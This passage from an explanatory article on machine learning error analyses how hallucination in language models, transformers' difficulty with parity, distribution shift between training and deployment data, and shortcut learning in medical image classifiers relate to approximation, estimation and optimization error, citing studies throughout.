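The short version of the theorem, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% false statements, is therefore accurate only for very large training sets. The bound for a million examples is low because the proof can guarantee little from a small sample, so it isn't evidence that models trained on less text hallucinate less. The theorem also describes a calibrated learner whose rate of false statements is at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the lower bound can hardly be improved for large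 samples.

### Is it estimation error?

The 2026 article classifies arbitrary facts as a case of estimation error, which mostly fits the exact definition. Pretraining uses the logarithmic loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to the text that appeared. Suppose the network is large enough to store every birthday, which makes the approximation error zero, and 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training. The Bayes predictor gives the right date a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. On those questions, a learner can do no better on average than to give each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. Averaged over all questions, the excess risk is 1.18.

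But other models fit the training data equally well. The data contain nothing about the missing people, so one such model answers "I don't know" whenever someone asks about them. Suppose it does so 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the 365 dates. It then makes a false statement on 0.2% of all questions instead of 20%, but its excess risk rises to 2.1 because the text it is supposed to predict always gives a date. Estimation error reflects the model's lack of the dates but not whether it makes one up, and here the error is larger for the model that almost never does.

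### Testing the singleton account

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements that each listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated, and the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 20%, about 10% of outputs were hallucinations. The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate because its bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models were less well calibrated when more facts were singletons. The singleton rate alone therefore doesn't predict the hallucination rate well, and Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model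 and data.

They also trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on made-up biographies. For the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The repetition added no facts and made calibration worse. Without it, the model's accuracy on direct questions kept improving slowly while hallucinations stayed high. So in real training runs too, fitting the text better can conflict with making fewer false statements. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

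Models also make mistakes about facts they have learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each give a description fitting two scientists, then a fact that rules one of them out. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, with web search turned off, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The questions were designed to mislead, so these percentages are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. But the results show that a model can store a fact and fail to apply it, in which case more examples of the fact might not help.

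The form of the training data can matter as much as the amount. A network that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer questions about B, a problem known as the reversal curse. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a proof, for one-layer transformers, that the problem goes away if the training set also contains statements of the form "A is A". These statements contain no new information, so an engineer who thought the training data lacked facts would be unlikely to try adding them.

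### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable language model can avoid hallucinating. They number all models and all possible inputs, then define the correct answer to each input so that it differs from the output of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong about at least one input. They also claim that every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof doesn't establish this. It pairs input k with model k mod (k + 1), which equals k, so each model is still paired with only one input.

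The stronger claim is nevertheless true. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and then explain why it has little practical importance. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose inputs n characters long have a total probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A model that is wrong on every input longer than 20 characters then fails on infinitely many inputs, but on fewer than one in a million of the questions it receives.

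Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm, given enough good data, can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. But they assume nothing about how the correct answers are structured, so "enough" could mean examples of nearly every question that users are likely to ask.

A more practical objection is that a model doesn't have to answer. Mohsin and colleagues base one of their proofs on the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. But their proof allows only "yes" and "no" as outputs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would predict text very poorly, so it doesn't contradict their theorem, which ties hallucination to calibration. They think hallucinations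 are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, so models will always need to abstain from some.

Deployed models still don't abstain nearly enough, partly because most benchmarks give no credit for it. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four of the leading models of the time the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The rates below follow from the accuracy that they report and from a second score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

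| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

For the consistency check, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the final answer was "I don't know". The check lost some correct answers (GPT-5 fell from 49% correct to 42%), but it removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong ones without any new training data. So the models' own outputs contain a good deal of information about which answers are guesses. SimpleQA questions are harder than most of what people ask, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the table does not show current models' error rates in everyday use.

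### Trigrams

A trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues use trigram models to illustrate a model class that is too limited for its task. Suppose the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" are equally common. The model must choose between "her" and "his" based only on the words "out of", so it picks "her" with the same probability q in both sentences. It is then wrong in a fraction q of the sentences about a man and 1 − q of those about a woman, which averages to 50% for every value of q.

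The Bayes predictor makes no mistakes here, so the approximation error is 50 points. More text and longer training would not reduce it. A wider window would, because "She" is eight words before the gap. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word contexts and 10³² eight-word contexts, and any training set would lack nearly all of the eight-word ones. A wider window would therefore reduce approximation error but increase estimation error, as in the classical trade-off.

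### Counting letters

Kalai and colleagues also asked several deployed chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, and told them to reply with just the number. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

Software cuts the text into tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and the chatbot's network receives a code number for each token instead of the letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to a "poor model", which can mean either that no setting of the weights can do the task or that some setting can but training did not find it. Only the first case is an approximation error.

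Their evidence that the model is to blame comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 spelled the word one letter at a time and counted correctly. This does not necessarily mean that V3 could have counted the letters too, even though DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 and the two have the same architecture.

Whether that follows depends on what the model class contains. If it contains only the functions that the network can compute in one step, R1's success doesn't prove that it contains a correct letter counter, because R1 took many steps. If it also contains the functions that the network can compute by writing text first, it does contain a correct letter counter, so the approximation error for this task is close to zero and V3's failure is some mixture of estimation and optimization error. The prompt included an instruction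 to leave out the steps that might have helped V3.

Even for a single step, a hard limit seems unlikely when the word is short. The network receives tokens rather than letters, but each token's spelling is fixed, so a network could store the number of Ds in each one (1, 0, 0 and 0) and add them up. This is not a proof, because nobody has measured the best single-step error rate that V3's architecture allows, but V3's mistake looks more like a poor fit than a limit of the class. Kalai and colleagues mention that the unusual prompt may also have contributed.

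Invented references raise the same problem of definition. Publications tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in résumés and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet chatbots have been notorious for making them up. The 2026 article suggests that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does, and calls this approximation error. But networks can store many arbitrary facts, as Zhang and colleagues showed by training them on random labels. If the weights could hold the titles but training didn't put them there, the failure comes from estimation or optimization error instead.

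### Functions that training rarely finds

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of ones. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Changing any one of the n bits in a string flips its parity, so no function is more sensitive to single-bit changes. For the majority function, which returns the more common bit, the average number of single-bit changes that flip the output is only about √n, and for a function that returns the first bit it is 1.

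Theorists first doubted that transformers could represent parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a 2020 proof that a simplified transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do so. In the simplified version, attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, picks out a single position at a time, whereas in real transformers it takes a weighted average over all positions. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that uses this averaging and computes parity, but training did not produce their solution.

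*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why these functions are hard to train. When attention averages over n positions, changing one bit typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. To turn that shift into a completely different answer, the network has to amplify it with very large weights or with layer normalization, which divides a set of values by their spread and so magnifies small differences when the spread is small. The same amplification also magnifies any small change in the weights.

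They proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity perfectly, with outputs of +1 and −1, then moving its weights in a random direction, however slightly, produces an average squared change in the output that is close to 1 or higher on long enough inputs. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in extremely narrow minima of the loss, and gradient descent is unlikely to reach them because it tends to settle in wide minima.

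Experiments agreed with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, the minima became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For three other functions (majority, the first bit and the average of the bits), sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely depended on length. In the successful runs on 25-bit strings, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness rose steeply.

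Failure to learn parity can be a clear case of optimization error. Suppose the training set contains every string of a given length, each equally often. The model class contains parity, so the approximation error is zero, and only parity fits all the examples, so the estimation error is also zero. A network that does no better than chance after training has an error rate of 50%, all of it optimization error. A larger transformer or more strings would not directly address the problem. A different architecture might, since older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learn parity easily.

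With fewer training strings, it is less clear which of the three errors is responsible. Hahn and Rofin also labeled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. On the full set of strings, the trained networks computed functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, which shows an inductive bias toward insensitive functions. But if a network fits its training strings perfectly and gets the others wrong, its optimization error depends on which of the tied minimizers of the training loss it is compared with.

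The result also complicates Wilson's suggestion that training finds compressible functions because they occupy more of the space of possible weights. Parity is compressible, since one line of code can compute it, but Hahn and Rofin show that the transformers computing it occupy very little of that space.

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. A transformer can give the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on to the end of the string. For 1011, with 1 for odd, that gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, the minima remained flat even for strings of around 300 bits. The improvement came from giving the network an easier function to learn at each step and correct intermediate answers to learn from,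 not from a better optimizer.

Parity is an artificial task, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that the sensitivity of multiplication and median-finding grows with input length in the same way as parity's. Transformers can in theory compute both without intermediate steps, so knowing only what a network can represent would not let us predict how much those steps help.

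Hahn and Rofin acknowledge the limits of their theorem. It concerns very long inputs and transformers that see the whole input at once, whereas chatbots process text from left to right. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes across it. Later proofs deal with learning itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that transformers can learn step-by-step reasoning that carries over to longer problems, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that they can learn to do without the written steps. A function that direct training misses may therefore still be learnable if training goes through the intermediate steps first.

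## Distribution shift as a missing term

A chatbot that invents birthdays or a transformer that can't compute parity already fails on its training distribution. Many other models do well on new data from their training distribution but worse in deployment. For example, hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a study in which the model performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed. One of several possible causes is that the hospitals' patients differ from those in the development data, and none of the three error terms would measure that difference.

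### Measuring risk on Q

Let R(f, P) be the risk of a function f on the training distribution and R(f, Q) its risk on the deployment distribution. The shift term is the difference between the two for the trained model:

shift term = R(trained, Q) − R(trained, P)

To get the excess risk on Q, we add the shift term to the three classical terms and subtract any rise in the Bayes risk, since even the best predictor may make more mistakes on Q:

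excess risk on Q = approximation + estimation + optimization + shift term − (Bayes risk on Q − Bayes risk on P)

Suppose a company buys the spam filter that has an error rate of 8% on P, where the Bayes predictor has 2%. The filter gets 15% of the company's email wrong, and the best possible predictor would get 4% wrong. The shift term is 7 points, and the excess risk on Q is 6 + 7 − (4 − 2) = 11 points. The three classical terms would still add up to 6 points if the filter got 50% of the company's email wrong.

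P and Q can differ in two ways. The company may receive more email in Portuguese, while everyone still agrees which Portuguese messages are spam. This is an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. Or the mix of email may stay the same, but staff want a newsletter that the annotators marked as spam. This is an outcome shift, a change in how the correct output depends on the input. Only an outcome shift makes some of the old labels wrong.

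### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how large the error on Q can get when a developer has labels only from P. One of their examples is also a spam filter, trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new one. For yes-or-no classification, they proved that every function h in the model class satisfies

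R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + ½d + λ

R(h, P) is the error rate on the training distribution, which held-out data can estimate.

The distance d compares the inputs of P and Q, without their labels. Any two functions in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of functions. If every pair of filters in the class disagrees about as often on the company's email as on the training email, d is small, even if the two sets of email look different to a person.

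The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on P and Q for the best joint predictor, the function in the class that makes this sum lowest. λ is large when no function does well on both distributions, which an outcome shift can cause. If newsletters make up 10% of email under both P and Q, but are spam only under P, every filter's two error rates add up to at least 10 percentage points, even though d may be zero.

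A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the best joint predictor misclassifies 4% of P and 5% of Q, so λ is 9 points, and ½d is 10 points. The trained filter misclassifies 8% of P, so it disagrees with the joint predictor on at most 8 + 4 = 12% of that email. The disagreement can be at most ½d higher on Q, which makes it at most 12 + 10 = 22%. The joint predictor is wrong on 5% of Q, so the filter is wrong on at most 22 + 5 = 27%, which equals its error on P (8) plus ½d (10) plus λ (9).

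The bound is of little use for deep networks, mainly because the distance covers every pair of functions in the class. A flexible network can usually tell inputs from P and Q apart, for example by how images from a particular hospital's scanner look. Its class may then contain two functions that agree on all of P and disagree on all of Q, in which case ½d is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. A larger class can lower λ because one function can treat the two kinds of input differently, but this ability also increases d.

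Estimating d is also hard. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish unlabeled inputs from P and Q, and they note that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most classes. Their estimate also requires a correction that grows with Vapnik's measure of capacity. For a class that can label 50,000 inputs in every possible way, a million unlabeled inputs from each distribution give a correction of about 4.8, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.1 would take about 3.6 billion inputs from each. Computing λ requires labels from Q, and a developer who has those can measure the model's error on Q directly.

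### Splitting the shift term

Cai and colleagues assume that the developer has some labels from Q, enough to test a model but not to train a new one. Their method divides the measured drop in accuracy between input shift and outcome shift.

The difficulty is that outcomes can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. If nobody over 25 appears in the training data, no one can say whether the relationship between age and employment changed for 40-year-olds. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution, S, which gives each input x a probability proportional to

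p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are its probabilities under P and Q. Suppose one group makes up 60% of P and 20% of Q, another 40% of both, and a third 0% of P and 40% of Q. Their shares of S are about 43%, 57% and 0%.

The method then moves from P to Q in three steps. It changes the inputs from P to S while keeping P's outcomes, switches to Q's outcomes while keeping the inputs at S, and finally changes the inputs from S to Q. The change in loss at each step is one part of the shift term. In practice p and q are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to predict which distribution an input came from and gives the most weight to inputs the classifier can't clearly assign to either one.

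Cai and colleagues tried this offline on US census data, predicting whether a person has a job. They arranged the shifts themselves. In one experiment, they left education out of the data, trained a model on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland. In the others, they trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population.

| | West Virginia to Maryland | Only people up to 25 | Too many people up to 25 |
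|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mix of familiar inputs (points) | 0.78 | 0.23 | 2.03 |
| Changed outcomes for the same inputs (points) | 6.29 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Inputs rare or absent in training (points) | 1.35 | 17.21 | 5.15 |
| Remedy | Add education | Collect data from all ages | Reweight existing data |
| Accuracy on Q before and after | 61%, 70% | 66%, 73% | 69%, 80% |

Most of the loss in Maryland came from outcome shift. People there tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so a person in Maryland and a person in West Virginia with the same recorded data had different chances of having a job. Retraining on the West Virginia data with education added raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no training data from Maryland. Once education is an input, the difference between the states is largely an input shift, so whether a shift concerns inputs or outcomes depends partly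 on what the developer records.

However, the sizes of the parts do not always determine which fix will work. In the last column, the largest part came from inputs that were rare in training, which would normally suggest collecting new data, but reweighting the old data worked well because that data included people of all ages. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary. The method also needs some overlap between P and Q and handles only average losses.

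Its most interesting result is that domain-adversarial training barely changed the total loss from distribution shift on a benchmark of satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward. This method aims to reduce the distance d directly by making a network learn internal features whose distributions on P and Q are hard to tell apart. It cut the loss from input shift in the features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But similar features no longer corresponded to the same outcomes in both periods, so the loss from outcome shift, given those features, rose from about zero to 5.3 points.

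### Which people lose most

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding groups for whom a model has become much worse than the average suggests. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of accuracy that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group that seems to have lost more accuracy than that, and the rest to test whether the loss is real, with separate tests for input and outcome shift. If the loss is real, further tests check whether a change in just a few variables could explain it.

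In one case study, a model trained on records from an academic hospital predicted which discharged patients would need an unplanned readmission. On records from a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who can't pay, its accuracy was 6.1 points lower on average and 15.4 points lower in a subgroup comprising 41.8% of the patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both kinds of shift, so the researchers suspected that the variable itself had changed. They found that the two hospitals' data extraction procedures computed it differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a significant subgroup loss from input shift. Collecting more patient records with the same faulty extraction would not have solved the problem.

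The other case study moved a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. The tests suggested demographic variables as the cause. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised its AUC from 69.2 to 74.8. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that the model ranks a random covered person above a random uncovered one. Retraining for everyone on all variables gave an AUC of 73.0, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

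Someone who knows the data needs to check SHIFT's explanations, because SHIFT flags a variable when a test fails to rule it out as an explanation, and with a small dataset the test may fail to rule out many variables.

### Is shift only estimation error?

A defender of the classical scheme could object that it needs no extra term. On this view, the population was always Q, the developer drew a biased sample from it, and the loss from learning on that sample is estimation error.

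Let "best for P" and "best for Q" be the functions in the model class with the lowest risk on each distribution. If the population is Q, but the empirical-risk minimizer (ERM) comes from examples drawn from P, the estimation error is

R(ERM, Q) − R(best for Q, Q) = [R(ERM, Q) − R(best for P, Q)] + [R(best for P, Q) − R(best for Q, Q)]

As examples from P accumulate, the ERM approaches the best function for P, assuming there is only one, and the left bracket goes to zero. The right bracket does not depend on the sample. If the best filter for P deletes the newsletters that the company's staff want, and those are 10% of their email, a billion more training emails will leave those 10 points of error in place. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves more generally that the function with the lowest population risk on P can be nearly perfect on P and still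 fail on Q. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) make the same point about biased data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and cite evidence that the robustness of CLIP, a large model of images and text, came from the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity.

The defender is correct in one special case. In lecture slides, Mohri defines sample bias correction as the problem in which P and Q have the same labeling rule and every input that occurs in Q can also occur in P. The developer can then weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), which makes the weighted average loss on P equal to the average loss on Q. With enough data from P, the function that minimizes the weighted loss approaches the best function for Q, and the right-hand bracket disappears.

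Reweighting can take a lot of data. If Portuguese messages are 1% of P and 40% of Q, each one gets a weight of 40 and every other message a weight of about 0.6. A training set of 100,000 emails is then equivalent to only about 6,100 emails drawn from Q, by the usual formula for effective sample size. The added error is estimation error, and more email from P reduces it.

Outside this special case, calling shift "estimation error" is consistent but misleading, because the standard remedy for estimation error is more data from the same source. Keeping P as the population and shift as a separate term makes it clear that more of the same data may not help, and that the developer may need to collect examples from Q, add a missing variable or correct an existing one. Defining the population as Q before collecting any data has a different advantage, since the developer must then decide where the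 model will be used and which people to sample. But developers often don't know everywhere a model will be used, and Q can change after they have sampled it.

Many projects have a large dataset from P and a few labeled examples from Q. Ben-David and colleagues analyze training on a weighted mixture of the two. Giving the Q examples more weight reduces the effect of d and λ but makes the result depend more on a small sample. In their sentiment classification experiments, an intermediate weighting beat using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

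### Does accuracy on P predict accuracy on Q?

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out data from P. This works even if accuracy drops in deployment, as long as the model that is more accurate on P is also more accurate on Q.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on P against its accuracy on Q after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy to the z-score with that share of the standard normal distribution below it (50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2). On many benchmarks the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a new test set collected to imitate the original, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on later satellite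 images. It explained only 54% among models trained from scratch to recognize animals in wildlife-camera photographs.

The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple case where the shift moves two bell-shaped clouds of points closer together. If the line has a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on P has 87.5% on Q, and one with 99% on P has 94.8% on Q, so the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 4.2. Training on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved models along the line but not off it. More data from P can therefore improve accuracy on Q, and can even shrink the shift term, but it doesn't produce a model that is unusually accurate on Q for its accuracy on P. The Ben-David bound can't explain this pattern, because it makes accuracy on Q predictable only when it is close to accuracy on P.

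Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

On the same benchmark, Teney and colleagues took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, versions with higher accuracy on P had slightly lower accuracy on Q. The pattern became obvious when they added a penalty that pushed the retrained layers to rely on different features. It also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. Earlier studies could easily miss it, because they often trained every model for the same time or kept only those with the highest accuracy on P. When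 Teney and colleagues restricted their results to models trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared.

Even a strong positive correlation between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q can hide a negative one on most of the test images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from a different source. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. This is possible because a model that is more accurate on P can be slightly less accurate on most patients in Q and much more accurate on the rest. If its accuracy is 1 point lower on three quarters of patients and 11 points higher on the remaining quarter, its average accuracy is 2 points higher.

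An algorithm searched for the images with the most negative correlation, so it might be expected to find some such subset by chance. To guard against this, the researchers used one set of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The result also varied by benchmark. On one that tests image classifiers on sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

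Researchers disagree about what the straight lines mean. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with a strong positive relationship can't test whether models rely on spurious features, whose link to the label doesn't hold in deployment. They think most popular benchmarks have this defect. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the lines as evidence that spurious features are harmless. But discarding every benchmark with a line would also discard real shifts under which more accurate models remain more accurate, and a developer needs to know which kind of shift to expect.

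Other methods try to predict accuracy on Q without labels from it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on groups with strong spurious correlations but do much better on groups without them. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, used only measurements from training on P, such as the model's confidence and the size of its weight updates. In a small laboratory experiment, networks classified handwritten digits in images where a colored pixel revealed the answer. Monin used a simple predictor to forecast, from the previous 100 training steps, whether a lasting gap between accuracy with and without the pixel would open within the next 200. It was right 71–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time when Monin applied it to a different architecture.

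## Shortcut learning

In Monin's experiment, a network could read the answer from a colored pixel instead of the digit's shape. Rules like this are called shortcuts. They predict well on the training distribution but fail in conditions where the intended rule would hold. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many known failures under this name. For example, an image classifier may recognize cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach.

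### Passing the held-out test

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to classify such images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere.

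A shortcut works on both the training images and held-out images from the same distribution, whereas an overfitted rule fails on the held-out images, and estimation error measures that failure. In the stars and moons example, the position rule and the shape rule both have zero population risk on P, so each is a Bayes predictor and has no excess risk to divide into approximation, estimation and optimization error.

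Showing that a model uses a shortcut is harder than suspecting that it does. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without affecting a model's predictions. Even if a network's internal features contain enough information to identify the hospital, its diagnosis may not depend on that information. Changing the suspected cue while leaving the medical content alone gives better evidence.

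### Three medical cases

In the laboratory study *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained networks on images from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on images from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

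The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. The same network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays at both training sites, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

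None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, which differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
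| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, but none of this advantage carried over to X-rays from Indiana. It is less certain whether the stronger association made the networks worse in Indiana, since there were only 39 positive X-rays from there and the confidence intervals overlap.

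In the pooled training distribution, an X-ray from Mount Sinai was more likely to have a pneumonia label, so the Bayes predictor for that distribution would use the hospital too. A network that ignored the hospital would have a higher excess risk.

Some early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem, because their developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset, with both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, then trained a network on each dataset and tested it on the other. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network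 and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other.

X-rays carry a marker that indicates the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources of the images. When the researchers pasted the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, the network's estimated probability that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect.

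DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out other explanations. Simpler models lost as much accuracy as the large network. The loss remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a different definition of the disease was not the cause. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that image sharpness and contrast were related to the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is evidence about the data rather than any particular model, but it suggests that careful collection can remove some shortcuts before training.

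Doctors often mark suspicious moles with a violet surgical pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes the clearest medical test of shortcut learning, an experiment outside routine use on a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

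| Images | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

Because the moles were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms. The researchers suggest that these arose because ink was more common in the melanoma images among the roughly 120,000 used to train the network, but this is a conjecture.

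### Shortcuts in language models

Sentence structure can also be a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 statements of fact, giving each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. Statements about countries, for instance, all followed the pattern "{X} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {Y}." The wording was deliberately vague, so that only the pattern indicated that the answer was a country.

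The largest model, with 13 billion weights, scored 0.94 on the facts in their usual pattern and 0.40 when the researchers put them in a pattern from another domain. Replacing words with their opposites in the usual pattern barely changed the score (0.93). But random words of the right grammatical type reduced it to 0.13, so the model did not rely on the pattern alone.

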